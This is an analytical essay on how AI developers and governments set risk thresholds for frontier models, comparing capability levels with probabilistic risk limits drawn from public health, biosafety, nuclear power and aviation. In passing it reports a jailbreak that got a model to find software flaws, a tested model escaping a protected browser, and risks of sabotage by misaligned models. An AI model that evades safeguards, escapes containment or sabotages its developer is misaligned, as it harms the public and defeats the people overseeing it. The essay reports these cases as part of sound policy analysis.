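| Governance, such as audits and clear responsibility for decisions | 20% | 75% |
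| Safeguards and other ways of treating risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Combining the best practices would help most with governance, where AI companies can borrow methods from other industries. It would help least with analyzing risk, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Companies also left themselves a lot of discretion, for example by writing that they "may consider" important steps like pausing development. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards slip across the whole industry.

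The scoring criteria come from a risk management framework that SaferAI's own staff helped write, so companies lost points for departing from SaferAI's view of good practice. The reviewers scored what companies had promised, not whether they kept their promises, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgment. Their results also predate the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and Google's policies. Two companies could both score highly without having matching levels. Both comparisons are reviews of documents, and neither tested whether different companies' procedures would give the same model the same rating.

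### From the Seoul promises to law

Many of these frameworks exist because of a summit in Seoul in May 2024. There, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, each promised to set and publish its own thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. At the same summit, 27 countries and the European Union said they would work on shared thresholds, but they did not agree on any at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

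Most efforts to manage these risks were still voluntary in early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

The code's safety chapter requires companies to define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do. For each kind of risk, companies must include at least one tier that their model has not yet reached. They may include risk estimates in their tiers but don't have to. They must separately estimate the probability and severity of harm, in either words or numbers.

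METR (2025) published a template, based mainly on the EU code, to help companies write such documents. It includes a section on risk tiers, but METR does not believe that following the template would reduce risks to an acceptable level. Using the template's headings may make frameworks easier to compare, but companies still write their own tiers.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to satisfy both the EU code and California law, and still uses its Preparedness Framework alongside it. The new document has three tiers each for cyberattack, weapons and loss of control. It has none for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI thinks it can handle better by monitoring how people use its products.

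OpenAI therefore has two scales for the same models. Tier 2 for cyberattack closely follows the definition of High, and tier 3 repeats the definition of Critical. But in the older document, severe harm starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while in the newer one it starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI lowered the dollar threshold by a factor of more than 100 but left the capability thresholds almost unchanged, so its definition of severe harm evidently has little effect on where its levels begin.

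The lower figures reflect California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it to follow California's law more closely. Both laws put a number on severity, but California's describes likelihood only as "foreseeable and material", which could mean a chance of one in ten or one in a thousand.

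California requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. A company that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law also gives companies an incentive to write vague frameworks, because prosecutors can much more easily check a promise to halt development at a precisely defined level than a promise to "consider appropriate measures."

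Lawmakers use compute to decide which models these rules cover. The EU's threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> operations, while California's law starts at 10<sup>26</sup> and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would exceed the EU's threshold but not California's. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, like Koessler and colleagues, argues that compute should serve only as a screen. Developers can arrange their training to stay under a limit, and later training can add abilities with very little computation. The article proposes combining the screen with tests of dangerous abilities and a power to update the criteria.

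### Tiers written for governments

Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strict limits on AI, proposed tiers for governments to apply in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). They depend on whether a system is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence:

| Tier | System | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | None |
| 1 | Strong in one | Possibly an approved safety case before deployment, depending on the use |
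| 2 | Strong in two | Registration before training; an approved safety case and independent audits before deployment |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety and security plan before training, and stricter conditions for deployment |
| 4 | Also above 10<sup>27</sup> operations in training, or 10<sup>20</sup> per second in use | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the limit |

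A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Under this scheme, national authorities would decide whether to accept a safety case, which would remove the conflict of interest companies face when they judge their own models. The tiers also define what a regulator should do at each step, including when to refuse.

Only the scheme's top tier is defined by something a regulator can count, the number of operations. Regulators would still have to judge whether a system was "strong" in autonomy or generality, and developers would have a clear incentive to dispute that judgment. Tiers 2 and 3 also depend on likelihood, because the developer's safety case has to show that the risk of major harm is below a level the authorities have set.

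### What officials relied on in June 2026

The US government has restricted access to released models without any public hazard scale. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the department had used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone to comply. The models became available again on July 1.

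Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable, the public version of the model. It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the technique had exposed a few minor, known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak.

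Anthropic had an interest in making the danger look small, and the government may have had evidence it didn't share, though officials did give the press some reasons. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites reports by Axios that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release. One official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, possibly within weeks. The article, which criticizes the decision, says that a report from Amazon apparently prompted the order, and that the order wasn't based on any formal testing or agreed thresholds.

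The government and Anthropic agreed that the underlying model was very good at hacking but disagreed about whether Fable's extra safeguards were strong enough, so a better capability level would not have settled the dispute. Anthropic said that testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. It also thought that narrower jailbreaks could beat every developer's safeguards, so banning models over them would stop nearly all new releases. Officials needed an agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a ban, but none existed. By September, OpenAI was working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks.

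Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI had shown officials the models' capabilities in advance, so test results may have influenced the request. But its announcement gave the request, not a hazard level, as the reason for the limit. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps amount to a licensing system.

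The executive order of June 2 had disclaimed any such system and called for a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models. According to a legal analysis in Just Security, the order could not have created a mandatory framework without a basis in existing law or a new act of Congress. The Brennan Center (2026) suggested that the chaotic order against Anthropic might preview how the administration would regulate AI in practice.

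The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders don't know whether it covers models based on a number, such as training compute, or on a classified assessment of their abilities. The framework leaves out models whose weights anyone can download. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer, an industry adviser, as saying the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3.

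None of these accounts describes a government decision that depended on a published level. The levels have influenced companies' decisions, as when Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards or OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development. Officials have so far acted on reports about particular models and on private discussions with developers.

Some critics of the June order want the government to have clearer power to do the same thing. Anthropic supports letting it block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Amodei renewed the call for legislation in November. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, provided that it discloses the restriction and courts can review it. A judge reviewing such an order would need to know what the government had to prove, and a published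 level could form part of that standard.

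## What is lost when a level leaves out likelihood?

A judge reviewing a ban on an AI model would want to know how much harm the ban prevents. A capability level could show that the model can help someone attack a power company or make a virus, but the judge couldn't learn from it how many people would try or how often they would succeed.

Officials have handled other dangers both with and without estimates of likelihood. The World Health Organization's cancer agency grades substances without stating how much cancer they cause, and its grades have confused the public. The US Congress withheld money for an animal-disease laboratory until it had seen a risk assessment, even though the plans already called for the highest biosafety levels. The laboratory's risk estimates turned out to be unreliable.

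### What officials can't work out from a level

The expected harm from misuse is the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the harm done by a success. Capability tests provide evidence about the chance of success and sometimes about the harm, but not about the number of attempts.

Suppose a model is at the same level for hacking and for biological weapons. Criminals use it for 10,000 hacking attempts a year, and 1 in 100 succeeds and does $1 million in damage, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. Terrorists use it for five attempts a year to make a weapon, and 1 in 1,000 succeeds and does $100 billion in damage. The expected harm from weapons is then $500 million a year, which makes them the bigger danger. But if terrorists make only one attempt every two years, it is $50 million a year, and hacking is the bigger danger. The model's levels are the same in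 both cases because its abilities are the same.

The number of attempts also determines whether a safeguard is worth its cost. If a safeguard costs $200 million a year and stops half of the successful weapon attacks, it prevents $250 million in expected harm with five attempts a year, but only $25 million with one attempt every two years.

Officials also can't use a level to tell how much a safeguard has helped. A filter that blocks dangerous answers doesn't change what the underlying model can do, so a level based on capability stays the same whether the filter stops half of all attackers or nearly all of them. Anthropic now uses "ASL-3" for the safeguards themselves, but officials can't learn from the label how much harm those safeguards prevent.

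### The case for acting without a number

The main argument for leaving out likelihood is that nobody knows it, and waiting to find out could be disastrous. The NIH wrote containment rules for recombinant DNA in 1976 without a record of past harm. Laboratories still keep close relatives of level 4 microbes at level 4 until they have enough data to reassign them. The World Health Organization now asks laboratories to judge likelihood for each procedure, but its method allows extra caution when information is scarce.

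A level can also help people agree on a precaution when they disagree about likelihood. Suppose two officials accept that a certain attack would cost $100 billion, but one puts its chance at 1 percent a year and the other at 0.01 percent. The first should be willing to pay up to $1 billion a year to prevent it, and the second up to $10 million. Both would support a safeguard that costs $5 million a year, so they can require it at a given level without settling their disagreement. If the safeguard costs $100 million a year, only the first would support it, and they have to argue about likelihood.

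Karnofsky's case for if-then commitments has a similar limit. He argued that skeptics could accept them because they would impose little burden until dangerous models arrived. This addresses disagreement about when models will become dangerous, but not about how often anyone would misuse them. A skeptic who expected very few attacks could have supported a commitment in 2024, when it imposed little burden. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that one of its models could help people with basic training make a known weapon, so that skeptic would now be supporting precautions whose burden is no longer hypothetical.

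### Processed meat and tobacco

In 2015, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, sorted substances and activities into five categories, from Group 1 (carcinogenic to humans) to Group 4 (probably not carcinogenic). The categories describe how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer, not how likely an exposed person is to get it (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2015).

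On October 26, 2015, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) announced that it had put processed meat, such as bacon and hot dogs, in Group 1, which also includes tobacco and asbestos. UICC's *IARC Monographs evaluate consumption of red meat and processed meat* (2015) reports that 22 experts from 10 countries did the review. They put red meat one category lower, in Group 2A, because the evidence from studies of people was limited.

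An Australian minister immediately called the comparison with cigarettes "a farce" (*Australia says linking sausages to tobacco risk 'a farce'*, Medical Xpress, 2015). Meat producers stressed that the agency had identified a hazard and not a risk (*Cancer 'hazard' not a cancer 'risk,' meat industry cautions*, Alberta Farmer Express, 2015). They had a financial interest in saying so, but the agency defined its finding the same way. Industry groups also complained that the agency had reviewed 940 substances and activities and cleared only one (*More criticism for WHO statement on cancer link with processed, red meats*, The National Provisioner, 2015). The agency chooses what to review partly on the basis of existing suspicions, so this record is less damning than it sounds.

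Scientists with no stake in selling meat also objected. Tom Sanders, a nutrition researcher at King's College London, told the Science Media Centre, which collects experts' comments for journalists, that the classification ignored the size of the effect. He said people who ate a lot of meat typically had 1.1 to 1.3 times the risk of bowel cancer of people who ate little. If 6 in 100 light eaters get the disease, between 6.6 and 7.8 in 100 heavy eaters would. Another comment to the centre gave the effect as one extra case among 100 people who eat bacon all their lives.

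Group 1 therefore gives very different levels of risk the same label. FoodNavigator's *Processed meat and cancer* points out that it includes plutonium, the combined contraceptive pill and Chinese-style salted fish, and compares the system to one that puts banana skins and cars in the same category because both definitely cause accidents. IARC's own *Q&A on the carcinogenicity of the consumption of red meat* (2015) attributes about 1 million cancer deaths a year worldwide to tobacco smoking, about 600,000 to alcohol and more than 200,000 to air pollution, all of which are in Group 1.

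The agency replied that people had misread the scale. WHO's *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* states that the categories do not measure the likelihood of cancer at a particular level of exposure. Kurt Straif, who ran the classification program, said in a press release carried by FoodBev (2015) that an individual's risk from processed meat was small but increased with the amount eaten. He added that the effect on public health was important because so many people ate it. This is a good reason to take the finding seriously, but it depends on the size of the risk and the number of people exposed, and the classification includes neither.

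The Johns Hopkins Center for a Livable Future's *Risk assessment and processed meats* defends the research and blames the agency's poor communication. Better wording might have helped, as it did when astronomers revised the Torino scale. But the agency could answer questions about likelihood because researchers had estimated deaths from several Group 1 causes. AI companies have no comparable figures for people who want to know what a level means for them.

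A substance can move up to the cancer agency's Group 1 because the evidence against it is stronger, even if it causes no more cancer than researchers previously thought, whereas an AI level is supposed to rise with the model's abilities. In practice, evidence affects AI levels too, as Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 showed. Misreading an AI level can also have more serious consequences, because the level usually requires the developer to do something, while the cancer agency's classification doesn't oblige anyone to stop selling processed meat.

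### Two estimates for one laboratory

The National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility in Manhattan, Kansas, is meant to replace an aging government laboratory on Plum Island, New York. One of its main subjects is foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely infects people but spreads easily among cattle and pigs. The United States has been free of the disease since 1929, and the law had kept research on the live virus off the mainland since 1937. The new site is in cattle country. The plans included level 3 rooms for infected livestock and level 4 laboratories for viruses that can kill people.

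Congress wanted more than a biosafety level, so its 2010 budget for the Department of Homeland Security barred spending on construction until the department had assessed the risks at the site and the National Academy of Sciences had reviewed the assessment. The law, which the National Research Council reprints, required models of how far the virus would travel after a spill, how it would spread among animals and what that would cost. The law didn't explicitly require the probability of an escape, but the department's assessment included probability estimates for many ways the virus could get out.

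The department concluded that the laboratory brought "extremely low risk" compared with the risk of the disease arriving from elsewhere. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2010) rejected this because the department had never estimated the risk from elsewhere. From the department's own estimates, the reviewers calculated a nearly 70 percent chance that an escaped virus would cause an infection outside the laboratory over its expected 50-year life, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion. They thought the true risk could be higher.

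A risk that looks small in any one year can become large over the life of a building. If the chance of an escape is 2.4 percent a year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is 1 − 0.976<sup>50</sup>, or about 70 percent.

Congress ordered a new assessment, which the department delivered in February 2012. It put the chance of an accidental release at about 0.11 percent over 50 years, or 1 in 46,000 per year. The first estimate, 70 percent, was more than 600 times higher. The gap is harder to explain given what each estimate covered. The first included only the two riskiest scenarios and only releases that caused an outbreak, while the second included 142 possible events and any release. If nothing else had changed, the second estimate should have been higher.

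A vice president of Kansas State University welcomed the new figure, saying that the risk dropped to 0.008 percent when tornadoes and earthquakes were excluded (KCUR, *Latest NBAF Report Cuts Risk Of Pathogen Release*, 2012).

The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) was much more critical. The reviewers thought the building plans were sound and accepted that more complete plans might explain part of the fall. But they concluded that the number was so low partly because the department had made questionable assumptions, such as that in at least one scenario the staff would make several times fewer errors than similarly skilled workers in similar facilities. They also thought the department had greatly overestimated the danger from earthquakes and tornadoes. The 0.008 percent excludes those two hazards, so it covers only the part of the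 estimate that the reviewers considered too low.

Small biases had also multiplied. The chance of an escape is often a product of several probabilities, so if three of them are each ten times too low, the answer is a thousand times too low. The department had also treated failures as independent. Suppose an air filter and its alarm each fail once in 1,000 days. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same day once in a million days. If half of the filter failures come from power cuts that also disable the alarm, both fail about once in 2,000 days, which is 500 times as often.

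The reviewers wrote that the assessment gave "a false sense of precision" and was not an adequate basis for judging the laboratory's risks. Changing the estimated chance of an escape from 70 percent to 0.11 percent could easily reverse a decision. At 70 percent, a $100 million safeguard that halves the chance of an escape would prevent about $3.2 billion in expected losses, using the lowest estimate of the damage, $9 billion. The same safeguard would prevent less than $30 million at 0.11 percent, even with the highest estimate, $50 billion.

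The episode suggests that AI risk will be hard to quantify. The department knew the virus and had detailed building plans, and the reviewers considered the methods of risk analysis mature enough, but there were too few comparable laboratories to check the results against experience. AI developers have less to work with, and like the department, they would be estimating the risks of a project they want to go ahead.

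But an estimate can improve a debate even when it isn't good enough to settle it. Because the department gave numbers, reviewers could show that its own estimates contradicted its claim of "extremely low risk", and they could identify the assumptions that had made the second figure too low. They could not have done either with only a verbal assurance or a biosafety level.

Nobody has yet been able to test either figure. *Manhattan's $1.25 billion animal disease research facility not fully operational, report says* (Chilson, 2026) reports that a federal inspector general found the laboratory was still not using its level 3 and level 4 areas. An outside review had found rooms that did not seal properly and problems with the continuity of the air supply. The Department of Agriculture, which took over the building in 2024, has had to spend $75.8 million on repairs. In this case the containment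 requirements were more useful than the probabilities, because an inspector can check whether a room is airtight and the government can keep dangerous viruses out until it is.

### Nuclear engineers and AI thresholds

Critics began making the same objection to AI levels within weeks of Anthropic's first policy. Siméon Campos, who worked on AI standards and had been studying nuclear safety, made it in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023). He argued that risk management means showing that risks are below an acceptable level, which requires first stating what likelihood and severity are acceptable. He thought capability tests were a good way to monitor a danger but no substitute for estimating it.

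Anthropic wrote that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own in the real world. Campos pointed out that this could mean a chance of 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000, and that even 1 in 100 would be alarming. If the unlikely event then happened, nobody could tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or had been unlucky. He made a similar point about a proposed bioweapons threshold, which a model would cross if it let most people with a life sciences degree match the abilities of specialists. Without a limit on the risk itself, there is no way to say whether a model that did this for only 10 percent of them would be acceptable.

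The safeguards leave out likelihood too. ASL-3 security was not meant to stop the most determined states, so Campos wanted to know how likely Russia or China was to steal a model and what would happen next. He proposed that an independent body choose forecasters and risk experts to estimate this, and publish their methods.

Campos took nuclear power as his model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor designs to have a theoretical chance of core damage of no more than 1 in 10,000 per year, and he noted that the best operating plants are at about 1 in a million. When engineers began making such estimates in the 1970s, they had few accidents to learn from, but they could divide a reactor into parts and study how each one fails. Campos acknowledged that nobody can yet do this for a large AI model. He concluded that a developer who doesn't understand a system well enough to show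 that it is safe has failed at risk management. This view puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor put it on the people who want restrictions.

His figures show how hard the task is. Forecasters and AI safety researchers he informally asked put the yearly chance of extinction from an ASL-3 system several times higher than 1 percent, and as high as 5 percent. If 5 percent were correct, humanity would still have had about a 93 percent chance of surviving the year and a half since Anthropic first applied ASL-3, so our survival is very weak evidence against that estimate.

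Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineering specialist, also compares AI with nuclear power, but she is far more skeptical about the risk of extinction. In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, Khlaaf (2023) complained that AI companies compared their technology to nuclear weapons while resisting the kind of regulation that applies to nuclear plants. Nuclear regulators examine every component, down to the concrete, because small failures can combine into a disaster.

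*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) traces the practice of setting risk limits to the engineer Chauncey Starr, who proposed that the risk from nuclear power should never exceed about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level people accept in everyday life. He thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate risks and society should decide how much risk to accept. Khlaaf and West object that AI companies now do both. They also criticize company frameworks for promising to avoid a "catastrophe" without defining the word or giving a probability.

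As an alternative, they point to Safety Integrity Levels (SILs), which engineers use for protective equipment such as emergency shutdown systems.

| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 to 10% | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.1 to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.01 to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.001 to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

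Suppose pressure in a chemical plant rises dangerously once every ten years, and the relief system fails 1 time in 100. The plant will explode about once in 1,000 years. A system that fails 1 time in 1,000 would reduce that to once in 10,000 years, and the owner can compare this benefit with the system's price. ASL-3 doesn't permit this calculation, even though it looks like SIL 3.

SILs show that an ordered scale can include likelihood, but they would be difficult to copy for AI. Unlike a relief valve, an AI safeguard faces opponents who search for ways to make it fail. A filter that blocks 99.9 percent of this month's jailbreaks could stop working next month if someone publishes a new trick. Khlaaf and West also want engineers to assess a system for a specific use, as aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design. That approach suits their main concern, AI systems that help choose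 military targets, much better than it suits a chatbot that people use for almost anything.

Khlaaf and West call many claims about dangerous AI capabilities speculative. Their criticism is harder to defend for claims about hacking now that OpenAI's testers have watched Astra break out of a well-protected browser. But such a test can't determine how much risk the public should accept or who should decide.

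Numerical limits can also come under pressure. According to Guerra and Khlaaf, policymakers who want to build nuclear plants faster are now trying to relax long-established limits on nuclear risk. But a change to a number is easy to see. If a government raises the permitted chance of an accident from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, anyone can tell that it is accepting ten times as much risk. If an AI company rewords a threshold such as "meaningful help", outsiders may not be able to tell whether the new threshold is stricter.

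### What the policies' defenders replied

Defenders of the AI policies mostly conceded that the policies were incomplete. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, commented on Campos's essay that he agreed they were insufficient but thought this was beside the point. He thought putting them into law would make it easier to pass better rules later, and that there would be many opportunities to do so as AI became more important to the economy. His essay *RSPs are pauses done right* argues that campaigners for a pause in AI development had no coherent policy, while responsible scaling policies were a concrete proposal that governments could adopt as a first step.

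*Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, by someone who had helped refine the idea, argues more modestly that even an early policy such as Anthropic's creates urgency around important safeguards and makes a pause more likely if those safeguards aren't ready in time. The essay does not regard voluntary policies as a substitute for regulation.

These replies defend the policies as a political strategy but don't explain how to compare dangers or decide whether a safeguard is worth its cost. Campos also objected on political grounds. He feared that policymakers would adopt the companies' framework without noticing that it didn't limit risk, and that there would be too little time to correct the mistake.

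Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since returned to the subject, as Hubinger expected. California's law is as vague about likelihood as Campos had feared, but the EU's code of practice does require companies to estimate it.

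## Can likelihood be added back?

AI companies have begun to put likelihood back into their assessments, but mostly in words. In its Risk Reports, the first of which appeared in February 2026, Anthropic rates four risks after accounting for its safeguards. It rated the risk from automated research "very low". It rated the risks of sabotage by its own models and of the production of known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and the risk of the production of new ones low, but "with substantial uncertainty". The summary table contains no probabilities.

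Readers can't tell from these grades how large a risk is or how much it has changed. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), but the risk could have doubled or grown a hundredfold. The February report does use a number for sabotage, but only a relative one. Anthropic prioritizes sabotage that could make another catastrophe at least 50 percent more likely. If the chance of that catastrophe is 1 in 10, a 50 percent increase adds 5 percentage points, but if it is 1 in 10,000, the increase adds only 0.005 percentage points. Anthropic also concluded that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test", which outsiders can hardly check without knowing how large the expected harm is.

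Verbal grades are also hard to correct. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" grade for automated research, but METR had no figure to recalculate. The August report disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic issued its February grade for known weapons during that period. If the grade had come from a published calculation, readers could have recalculated it without the filters for those users.

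### Working backward from an acceptable risk

Koessler and colleagues proposed in 2024 that companies and regulators first set a risk threshold, which is the most risk they are willing to accept. They would then build a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI system's abilities to harm, and use it to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold, and testers then mainly have to find out what the AI system can do.

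Suppose a regulator decides that a new AI model may add at most $50 million a year in expected damage from one kind of cyberattack. Criminals make 1,000 such attacks a year, 1 percent succeed, and each success causes $10 million in damage, so the expected damage is already $100 million a year. A model that raised the success rate to 1.5 percent would add the full $50 million. The capability threshold is therefore the level of ability that would raise the success rate to 1.5 percent, and someone has to work out which test result corresponds to it.

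A published limit holds different dangers to the same standard and prevents a company from deciding after testing that a higher risk is acceptable. But it gives the company a stronger incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify the estimates, or that companies ask separate assessors about each step, so that no assessor estimates the total risk.

Risk estimates could still inform decisions without determining them. A company might estimate that one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk but keep the threshold anyway, because the capability is very beneficial or because the company has good reasons to distrust the estimate. That is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it also lets a company dismiss an estimate it doesn't like.

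Even with perfect estimates, people would still have to agree on how much risk to accept, and older industries haven't. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. Maritime regulators tried to set their limit systematically by estimating how much society benefits from aviation per death, using company revenue as the measure. That would work badly for AI, since much of the value of a scientific discovery may never show up in a company's revenue.

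A risk limit also means little unless it specifies what it covers. American regulators used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from rocket launches. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total allowed risk about the same. If an AI regulator set a separate limit for each new model, the total allowed risk would rise every time a company released one.

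### The aviation comparison

The best-known risk threshold is aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. For an aircraft flying continuously, this would mean one such failure in about 114,000 years.

In February 2025, the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute brought experts from aviation and nuclear power together with AI companies and regulators. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit* summarizes their discussion of such limits under the heading "Beware the analogy". Participants pointed out that advanced AI systems are new and constantly changing, that there are few past incidents to learn from, and that people use the systems for too many purposes to foresee all the risks. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when engineers began to discuss thresholds for it.

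The reply is fair, but nuclear engineers could study how each part of a reactor fails, and nobody can yet do this for a large AI model. AI also lacks an obvious equivalent of a flight hour. If people had a billion conversations with a model every day, a limit of one disaster per billion conversations would permit a disaster a day.

Participants also warned that numbers can hide value judgments by making them look like technical findings. Engineers can estimate whether an aircraft meets a "one in a billion" standard, but someone else had to decide that this was safe enough.

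### Building an estimate of expected harm

Koessler and colleagues' method depends on risk models, which hardly existed for AI in 2024. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explain how to build them. One of the authors is Siméon Campos, who had complained in 2023 that Anthropic's policy left out likelihood. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a workshop on the subject, counts their work among the few publications that give the field a method. It has six steps:

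1. Choose a set of representative scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a type of attack.
2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that each step succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI, from past incidents where possible.
4. Choose indicators of what AI models can do, such as scores on a benchmark.
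5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the answers in a computer simulation that repeatedly picks values from the experts' ranges, which gives a range for the yearly damage.

The fifth step connects capability to likelihood. Experts look at a benchmark task and imagine a model that can reliably do that task but nothing harder. They then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal gang with that model would be to write working malware. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence in that range. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them.

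The researchers also tested whether an expert reviewer would catch mistakes in the estimates for attackers without AI. They secretly changed 3 of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity specialist, along with the reasons for them, and the specialist objected to all 3. This is encouraging, but the test involved one reviewer and a subject with plenty of past data.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Of the 43 specialists they approached, nine agreed to take part. One scenario alone, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, required about 50 estimates from each specialist per round. The specialists disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about the chance that a step would succeed. Their disagreement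 about quantities grew as the imagined model became more capable. The method therefore works worst for some of the quantities that a capability level leaves out, and for the more capable models that worry people most.

Because so few specialists were available, the researchers had a language model estimate the other eight scenarios, telling it to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware scenario, which had both human and model estimates, the model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70 percent lower. Multiplying three quantities that were each 70 percent too low would make the total about 37 times too low. In some cases, the human experts expected an increase in total risk more than ten times what the model's answers implied.

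According to the calculations, the AI models of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell in the other two, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The researchers attribute these decreases partly to a flaw in the simulated experts' answers, which often had much narrower ranges than the estimates without AI and so left out some of the worst outcomes. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now.

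An explicit estimate can be useful before it is accurate. If a risk model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold, but yearly losses barely change, researchers know they have to revise the model. They can also see which assumption divides the experts and collect data on it. Forecasters of human extinction have no comparable way to learn from their mistakes. The experts' judgment of how a benchmark score translates into crime remains in dispute, and they have to update it often. One of the study's two benchmarks was Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. When the researchers ran their simulations in October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55 percent of it. By July 2026 the best models scored about 93 percent, too high for the benchmark to distinguish between them.

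### Translating company thresholds into dollars

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to use expected harm to compare the companies' thresholds. Because the companies word their hacking thresholds so differently, Anterola and colleagues convert them into one unit, the extra harm per year. For one kind of attack, the formula is:

Added harm = s × [(N<sub>1</sub> × P<sub>1</sub> × H<sub>1</sub>) − (N<sub>0</sub> × P<sub>0</sub> × H<sub>0</sub>)]

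Here N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that each succeeds, and H is the harm done by a success. The subscript 1 means with AI and 0 means without it. The multiplier s adjusts the danger for the form of access. It is 1 if anyone can use the model through the company's servers, lower if the company restricts access, and higher if anyone can download the weights.

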